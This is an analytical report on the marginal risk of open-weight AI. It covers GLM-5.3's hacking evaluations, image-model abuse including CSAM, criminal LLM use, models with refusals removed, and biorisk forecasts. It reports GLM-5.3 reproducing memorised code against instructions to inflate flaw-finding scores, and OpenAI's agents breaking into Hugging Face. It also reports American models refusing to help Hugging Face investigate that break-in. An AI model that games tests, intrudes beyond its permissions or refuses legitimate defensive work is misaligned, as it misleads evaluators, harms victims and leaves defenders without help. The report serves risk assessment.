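Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it started with access to one application, reached internal services and coordinated work across several machines. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

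Irregular's testing also gives a reason to be careful with other evaluators' scores, because a model can find planted flaws by remembering the original code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it reviewed, the model had used its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. A real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean copy to compare against, so tests like this can overstate how good a model is at finding such flaws. Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, so comparisons between models may be less distorted than the scores themselves.

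Japan's AI Safety Institute published its assessment on 30 October. At the start of that month, it had reported that advanced exploit building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had based that conclusion on tests of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month, so the institute repeated the tests with the newer model.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes a badly flawed first attempt to evaluate GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, in which the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. The institute found in the records that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings, two of which affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. An evaluator who stopped after the first run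 would have published a falsely reassuring score, less than a tenth of the later one.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws where it reached the top level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

Each model had one attempt per flaw. The institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 is more reliable than comparing it with Opus 4.8. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw. The institute warns that it tested V8 by itself, without the other protections in a real browser, and that the model's training data may have included information about these flaws.

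### Where the assessments agree and differ

Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute scored GLM-5.3 at 54%, 61% and 52%, respectively, on ExploitBench. CAISI kept the best of three attempts, which probably explains much of its higher score. Anthropic got a complete exploit in 12% of attempts, or about 5 in 41, which is close to the 7 in which the Japanese institute saw the model run arbitrary code. All four used the same 41 flaws in the same piece of software, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Irregular's network attacks and Anthropic's browser test are useful because they measure something else, and they also show a large advance over earlier open-weight models.

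The assessments seem to differ more on how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier. Anthropic found it nearly level with Mythos Preview, while CAISI put it four months behind the frontier. These findings may be compatible, because Mythos Preview was already four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and newer closed models had surpassed it. Epoch AI later estimated a gap of six to seven months, using a different mix of tests.

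Z.ai's best headline result was that GLM-5.3 beat every American model on CyberGym, which mostly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. It scored 84.5%, and the next best model scored 83.8%. With 1,507 tasks and one attempt at each, a 0.7-point gap could be due to chance. The same models are more than 20 points apart on ExploitBench, so the CyberGym result is very weak evidence of which model is better at building attacks.

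### The same model under three baselines

Z.ai's model card lists scores for most of the relevant models side by side. The scores are the company's own, but they are close to outside testers' results where the two overlap.

| Model | Who could use it in August 2026 | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Building exploits (ExploitBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 77.2% | 24.4% |
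| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 78.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public, with safeguards | 83.6% | 76.5% |

**Earlier open-weight models.** GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits than Kimi K3, the best exploit builder that people could already download. Its ExploitBench score is 22 points higher, and on another of Z.ai's tests it built exploits for 130 of 869 flaws within six hours, compared with 70 for K3. The more important difference is one of kind, since GLM-5.3 ran code of its choosing for 7 flaws in the Japanese test, while K3 never did so in the British and American tests. GLM-5.3 is also easier to run because it has 753 billion weights, about a quarter as many as K3. The release added much less to the ability to find flaws, where GLM-5.3 scores only 4.5 points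 higher than K3.

**Publicly available closed models.** GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing for an attacker who can get GPT-5.6 Sol to cooperate, since Sol scores 22 points higher on exploit building. If the attacker can't, Sol hardly belongs in the baseline, and the relevant comparison is again Kimi K3. The model card doesn't specify whether Sol's filters were on during that test, which is the most important missing detail.

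**Closed models limited to vetted users.** GLM-5.3 adds almost no new capability compared with Mythos Preview, which already existed and was about as strong. But someone planning an attack could not log in to Mythos Preview, so its existence doesn't make the release of GLM-5.3 safer. The comparison does show how long the restriction worked. Anthropic's partners had a little under five months before anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits.

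Whether GLM-5.3 appears to add risk can therefore depend on which model a score is attributed to. Z.ai's card also lists a score of 78.0% on ExploitBench for Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the same score for Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts. If the score belongs to Fable 5, attackers may have had another strong alternative to GLM-5.3, whereas almost none of them had access to Mythos 5.

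For most attackers, the right baseline is probably between the first two, since closed models' safeguards stop only some of them. The release probably added the most for moderately skilled people, who can set up a model and choose a target but could not write a browser exploit themselves.

### Spread to attackers, or help for defenders

On one reading, the release gave attackers an ability that Anthropic had withheld from them. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned three days after Z.ai's announcement that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." Brockman and Fasano's group work for companies that compete with Z.ai. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta and does not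 work for a competitor, discussed in an interview with ChinaTalk how governments could train models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into weapons.

On the other reading, defenders got the same tool and had months to prepare for it. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, publicly urged organisations to act. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict such abilities to well-meaning users. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued restricted access leaves out open-source developers and small security teams. There is some evidence for this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. Saxe also thinks AI has favoured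 defenders so far.

The two readings differ mainly on how much of the preparation reached the systems that attackers would choose. Anthropic's partners found 10,000 flaws and Z.ai reported 2,436, but neither figure shows how many were repaired. Even a repaired flaw stays useful to attackers until people install the update. Chmura expected in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase, and GLM-5.3 makes this kind of work cheap. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model built an exploit for a publicly known flaw for $20.40. A five-month head start helps Apple and Google much more than a hospital that rarely updates its equipment. The hospital can also download GLM-5.3, but it may have no one to run it.

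Z.ai's two-week delay was probably too short for software makers to fix more than a thousand flaws and for customers to install the fixes.

### After the release

According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert had taken the possibility seriously in April, when he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight model at the level of Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares about open models. In October he concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden break. He also admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

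This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied that serious harm would follow quickly and visibly, but only weak evidence against a moderate increase in attacks. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether they used one, and a break-in can go unnoticed for months. Lambert also points out that most documented attacks with AI involved closed models. That may be partly because the use of open models is harder to detect, since no provider monitors a model that an attacker runs privately.

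The defensive benefits are also hard to measure. Z.ai's disclosures and the browser flaws that Anthropic reported can be traced to GLM-5.3, but both came from organisations that could have used the model even if its weights had not been public. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in one month, but download counts don't show how people used the model.

This case shows that a restricted ability became downloadable in less than five months and that other people removed the model's refusals within days. One case isn't enough to determine how many attacks the release caused, because nobody can observe the same autumn without GLM-5.3. The comparison will get harder because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so an attacker who uses an open-weight model in 2027 will have had at least two good ones to choose from.

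## Misuse observed in the world

The clearest evidence that open-weight releases have added harm comes from image and video generators. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of marginal risk for only one misuse, child sexual abuse images. Researchers have since measured both the images and the models that people use to make them.

### How people adapt image models

Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open-weight image models, is worse at drawing a particular person than people in general. Users can improve the likeness by training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of added weights, on photographs of that person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that creators needed as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

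Offenders use the same method to make images of child sexual abuse. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material, found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that some of these models could depict identified victims of past abuse. One victim, whom the foundation calls Olivia, is now in her 20s, and offenders have shared free LoRAs trained on images of her abuse as a young child.

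Newer tools can work from a single photograph, which puts many more people at risk. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the website 4chan where users ask strangers to make sexual images of real people. They found 24,105 such images and videos from 41 days in early 2026, and about 56% of them targeted people who were not celebrities. They compared this with 4.7% in earlier studies, but one site in those studies allowed only celebrities, so the real change is probably smaller.

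### Tracing the images to open models

Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each image or video. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and 15.3% to Flux, both open-weight families. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, which are also open-weight. The detector can be wrong, and these shares exclude partly edited real photographs, so the figures are rough. But Wan's lead is too large for ordinary errors to explain.

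Wan's developers reported that they had filtered inappropriate content out of its training data, but people can still fine-tune the model to produce sexual videos. Filtering may work better against biological weapons, because the filtered-out material is much harder to find than pornography.

Offenders who use AI to make child abuse images mostly choose open models, which the Internet Watch Foundation calls their "tool of choice" because they run offline, accept any request and have no moderation. On some dark web forums, users warn each other against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the company could identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such a service. This affects the baseline for judging the marginal risk of an open-weight release, because a closed service adds little to what offenders can do if they refuse to use it.

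Hawkins and colleagues counted uploads of models depicting real people on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month the open-weight model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The timing suggests that Flux's release contributed to the increase.

The other increase was in AI-generated abuse videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page reports that its analysts recorded 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and the foundation thinks they may have contributed. It warns that its counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

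The foundation's analysts believe that some offenders switched from AI-generated still images to video in 2025, when its figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third, to roughly 4,600. The number of videos therefore overstates how much extra material the new models caused. But the videos were also more extreme, with 65% in the most severe legal category, compared with 33% of AI-generated images. The fall in still images didn't last. The foundation assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a report by bdnews24.

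This evidence of marginal risk is much stronger than the evidence for language models, though it does not give a precise figure. Researchers can trace many of the images to open-weight models, and many offenders reject closed models.

### When a closed service has weak safeguards

Closed image services have usually contributed less to misuse than open-weight models because they can filter requests and results, and because users know the provider may keep records. Grok was a large exception. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used it to undress or sexualise other people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

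The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, and the figure for children is based on only about 100 of them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing.

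Far more people used Grok this way than post on the 4chan board, although many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis rather than explicit sexual scenes. A closed model can therefore cause harm on a huge scale if its provider doesn't enforce limits. But the provider can also add limits later, as X did when it restricted the feature on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly still edited photographs to undress people.

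### What happens when sites remove adapted models

By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity," and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,100 models depicting real people, and 96% of them depicted women. In May 2025, Civitai removed models that depicted real people.

Some of this activity moved elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that people briefly shared more of these tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests the removal may have caused the rise. Cui and colleagues found that users of the 4chan board shared nearly all their sexual models through one archive site. Other sites had at least once deleted 63% of the models shared there, but people could still download them.

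Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked at eight sharing sites and counted 23,947 image models whose creators advertised them for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict. Of these, 1,105 were for depicting minors in sexual contexts. About 12% were still available through an archive after their original site had banned them. The total includes many models for legal pornography or for copying copyrighted characters, and it counts versions and copies separately, so it is not a count of models for abuse.

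Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised for depicting real people, far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai alone. The studies used different methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Civitai's removal of these models probably made them harder for casual users to find, though determined users could still get them.

### Criminal use of closed language models

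Most documented crimes committed with language models involve closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Reuters reports that one was a suspected espionage campaign linked to Russia. In most of the operations, the AI carried out or coordinated the work, and people often only supervised it.

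The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none used the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. Open-weight models have since matched or passed some versions of Opus at hacking, so an attacker whose account Anthropic closes can now continue with a model of similar ability that nobody can take away.

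An earlier Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This figure covers only one company's accounts and doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded or how many would have happened without Claude.

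### Criminal use of open language models

The public record of misuse is much thinner for open-weight models, but it includes some cases. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described malware that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's API, and ran the commands that the model returned. Investigators could identify the model because the malware named it in its requests to an outside service. Identifying it would have been much harder if the hackers had written the commands in advance with a model on their own computers.

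Other evidence concerns tools and intentions rather than attacks. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used language models that don't refuse requests. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. Publishing such a tool doesn't mean that anyone has used it in a successful attack.

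Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language hacking forums discussed how easily they could get around its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that the model could replace the malicious chatbots and stolen API keys that criminals buy from one another. If so, one effect would be to make existing crime cheaper. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen in real attacks were still not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

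### Counting models without refusals

People have published thousands of language models with their refusals removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models of this kind published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home. It used a language model to classify them, with no human check, so its totals are approximate.

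Removing refusals has also become easier. Until November 2025, most people who did it needed to understand how a model works internally. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. The number of new models with refusals removed, not counting copies, rose from about 89 a month to about 338, according to 10a Labs. Deleting an original has little effect because other accounts have usually copied it already.

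The number of applications began to rise earlier, in mid-2025, when popular software made the models easier to install. Convenience therefore seems to have mattered more to application makers than the supply of new models. The most common size was also between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many home computers. These counts show that stripped models are common, but they are weak evidence of how many people use stripped versions of models as large as Kimi K3.

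Downloads are an even weaker measure of misuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, which implies about 179 million in total. But the tenth most popular model had more than 2.5 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. The number of downloads can also differ from the number of users, because one server may download the same file many times and one person can share a downloaded copy with thousands of others.

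Many people also have lawful reasons to want a model without refusals, such as writing fiction or testing their own security. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 37% were general chatbots and 16% processed documents. It could not tell whether the 75% that weren't explicitly malicious served harmful purposes.

Surveys of servers have similar limits. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly accessible computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models. A scan like this misses every computer behind a firewall, where a careful criminal would put a model. It also can't show what the owners use their models for.

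### Why the records are lopsided

A company that serves a closed model can look for crime in its own traffic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how detection tools or outside partners flag suspicious activity, investigators review what the user did, and the company bans the account. Nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer, and an attacker who rents access to an open-weight model can avoid hosts that monitor their customers.

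The number of known cases depends on both how much misuse happens and how much of it someone detects:

known cases = actual cases × share detected

In a hypothetical case, criminals carry out 100 serious operations with closed models and 100 with open ones. Providers detect half of the first group and investigators detect 5% of the second, so the public knows of 50 cases with closed models and 5 with open ones. Closed models would then appear to cause ten times as much crime as open ones, although both cause the same amount.

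Many known cases of misuse involve closed models, and few involve open ones. Misuse of open models may be harder to detect, or attackers may prefer closed models, which are more capable and don't require expensive hardware. Either explanation would produce this pattern, and nobody knows the real detection rates, so the known cases do little to show whether hidden misuse of open models is common.

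Published cases aren't a fair sample of closed-model misuse either. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Anthropic said in its August 2025 report that its cases probably reflect patterns across all frontier models. That is plausible for closed models with similar abilities, but Anthropic can't observe what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

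### Whether large harms would be visible anyway

One reply is that large harms would be noticed through their effects, even if nobody could see the model. This is largely true of abusive images. Offenders make them in private but often share them, so analysts can count them and sometimes identify the model from traces in the files. But the Internet Watch Foundation thinks much of the material stays on private devices and encrypted networks.

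The reply is less convincing for cybercrime and espionage. Investigators can rarely tell from the damage which model criminals used, and spies try to leave no visible effects. A sudden, very large increase in attacks would still be hard to miss, and investigators would look for a cause, but a 10% increase could easily be lost in normal year-to-year variation. Even if analysts noticed it, they would struggle to separate the effect of open-weight models from that of closed models, which improved over the same period.

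Examining attacks is more informative than counting the ones that people have linked to an open model. Security researchers can judge the quality of malware without knowing what wrote it, so Baker's observation is evidence that AI had not yet transformed most cybercrime when GLM-5.2 came out. But the observation predates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are both much better at hacking.

### Defensive use

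The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, after American models refused to help.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. Both points can be true, since Hugging Face can run a large model in an emergency and most hospitals can't.

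Other defenders have found GLM-5.2 useful. Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend to customers who want near-frontier results.

Defensive benefits, like harms, should be measured against what was possible without the model. If Hugging Face could have done the same work with an older open-weight model, GLM-5.2 added only the difference in speed or quality. A closed provider could also have given Hugging Face a version with fewer restrictions, although arranging that during an attack might have taken too long. The incident shows that a downloadable model can help when closed ones refuse, but a single case can't show whether open-weight models help defenders more often than attackers.

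### Mass-casualty harm

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model. This absence is more informative than the lack of known cybercrime cases, because an attack that killed thousands of people would be obvious and governments would investigate it thoroughly. It is good evidence that publishing capable models does not quickly lead to frequent disasters.

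The record of observed misuse is much weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common harms. If open-weight models add a yearly chance p of a disastrous attack, the chance that they cause none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Added chance of an attack per year | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

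Two years without an attack would count noticeably against an added risk of 50% a year, but they would be likely even if the added risk were 10%. A much smaller risk could still be serious. An added 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year.

The most capable open-weight models have also been public for only a few months, and a group that started planning a biological attack with one might need much longer to obtain materials and learn the laboratory work. Failed attempts could also go unnoticed, particularly if the people involved never contacted a supplier or an online service. Anthropic's report lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted, which it could detect because the users were on its own service.

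## Expert forecasts and numerical risk estimates

Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so researchers have no past cases to count, and they cannot ethically test whether a volunteer with an open-weight model could cause one. For harms like this, they ask people to estimate probabilities. They can ask for the probability of the whole disaster, or they can divide an attack into parts, ask for the probability of each part, and multiply the estimates.

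Engineers in other dangerous industries also use expert estimates where they lack data, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes this practice in nuclear power. People who estimate the risk of cyberattacks can start from decades of breach reports. Biology has no comparable database of attacks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), so experts have to reason about events that haven't happened.

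### A 2025 forecast of human-caused epidemics

The best-known forecast of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which in 2025 was the largest study of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshop attendees may worry about the subject more than other biologists do.

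Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen AI capabilities, assuming that AI had reached that capability.

| What participants assumed | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
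| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with a package of safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the medians are right, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. An AI that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus seems far more dangerous than one that does well on a test, yet the median estimate for the first AI is lower. Participants may have taken doing well on the test as a sign of much broader ability. Whatever the reason, the estimates seem to depend a good deal on which capability the question describes.

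The experts were also wrong about timing. Most expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This shows that the panel knew less about AI than about biology, but it doesn't automatically mean that the true risk is 1.5%.

These numbers compare a world where AI has a capability with one where it may not, regardless of who provides it. Even if they are accurate, they don't measure the marginal risk of an open-weight release.

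### The estimated effect of closed weights

The package in the last row required frontier models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures cut the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would remove about nine tenths of the risk that the AI capability had added.

The study treats closed weights and jailbreak protection as one measure, so it gives no separate figure for closed weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings mentions jailbreak protection and screening but not closed weights, so a reader could easily conclude that the estimate has nothing to do with open models. Someone arguing for restrictions could also wrongly credit closed weights with the whole reduction.

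Combining the two AI measures makes sense because each does little without the other, but it means the study can't show how much risk restricting open weights alone would prevent. The package also describes a rule for all frontier models, but by late 2026 people had already downloaded many capable ones.

### The 2026 update

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey by the same institute. The survey asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. In that trial, novices with language models did no better than novices with only the internet.

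They also asked about large outbreaks in 2028, but changed the question to cover any human-caused outbreak, explicitly including laboratory accidents, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, which is surprising because o3 had by then met the condition for which the median expert in the first study gave 1.5%. The second panel may have been less worried, or people may give a higher number when a question draws their attention to a specific danger. Because the two panels differed, we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

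Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. Someone in the first group could reasonably treat the danger as remote, while someone in the second would probably want urgent action.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told participants the results of the trial and showed them one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other forecasts, so it isn't strong evidence that the new median is more accurate.

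Virologists did worse than superforecasters at predicting the trial's result. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with models to complete the three core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The true figure was 5.2%. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but it gives some reason not to assume that the people who know the most biology make the best forecasts. The 15 participants who predicted the trial best put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, and lowered this to 0.10% after seeing the results. However, predicting how novices will do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting an epidemic.

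Across the two studies, experts expected AI to pass a difficult virology test later than it did, but overestimated how much it would help a beginner with practical work. Because these errors run in opposite directions, moving all the forecasts up or down would not correct them.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to estimate outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found a large benefit from models. The median estimate rose to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if 50% succeeded with models. The participants expected much smaller gains, predicting that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

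The outbreak forecasts are much harder to check. The question has a clear deadline, the end of 2028, but a single year without an outbreak would be almost as likely with a yearly risk of 1.5% as with 0.3%. Even 50 such years in a row would be less than twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

### Predictions about the first major attack

Researchers can also forecast what an attack would look like without estimating how likely it is. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions, which it calls falsifiable, and two invented scenarios.

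One prediction directly concerns open weights. Stephen Casper, a co-author who also led the review of open-weight safety research discussed earlier, expects that a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He explains this in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The authors count an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds they took from laws on frontier AI.

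As Casper states it, the prediction has no deadline, and nobody can check it until an attack happens and investigators identify the model the attackers used. It is also hard to prove wrong, because if a closed model did help terrorists kill 50 people, most observers would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. Setting a standard for good safeguards in advance, such as resisting a certain number of hours of expert attack, could fix this second problem.

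The prediction would say little about marginal risk even if it came true, because it covers open-weight and closed models together.

### Profiles of possible attackers

Any numerical estimate depends on who the attacker is, which developers often don't specify. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The table uses those attributes to describe two invented attackers.

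| Attribute | Attacker A | Attacker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Can run a downloaded model | Can fine-tune a large model |
| Prior domain knowledge | One university course | A doctorate in the subject |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Leads a group of ten |
| Operational infrastructure | A home computer | Servers and a workshop |
| Financial capacity | $5,000 | $2 million |
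| Time horizon | Three months | Three years |

Far more people resemble A than B, but B is much more likely to succeed. A developer that tests its model only with people like A could find almost no uplift and still release a model that helps B considerably. As a real case where the profile mattered, Zhang cites Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. We can infer little from that statement about how much the model would help a lone beginner.

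The profiles make estimates easier to compare, but they don't show how many people fit them or how many of those people want to attack anyone. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the expected threats are speculative worst cases, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology. This is a reason to keep estimates of likely attackers low, and it is stronger for biological attacks, which need a laboratory, than for hacking.

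### Multiplying the estimates

Once researchers have chosen an attacker, they can estimate the yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk calculated with a release and the risk calculated without it. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, an attacker who has an 80% chance at each of six steps succeeds 26% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 90%, the attacker succeeds 53% of the time, about twice as often. A modest error in the estimate for every step can therefore produce a large error in the result.

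*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI, the non-profit that later tested GLM-5.2, led the project. For each attack, the researchers first estimated the damage attackers would cause with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain hacking puzzles or exploit certain real software flaws.

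Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make the second set of estimates, and nine agreed. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because that one scenario already required 50 estimates from each of them. They answered separately, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

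The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the scenario that both groups estimated. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. One human expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third as large. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains that researchers are tempted to use simulated experts anyway because few people understand both AI and a particular danger, and surveying them is expensive.

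Broader questions allow larger panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. But participants could qualify through work on AI governance, so many may know little about how pathogens spread or how ransomware groups operate.

The best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cyber scenarios. In the other two, the estimate fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see which factor they disagree about.

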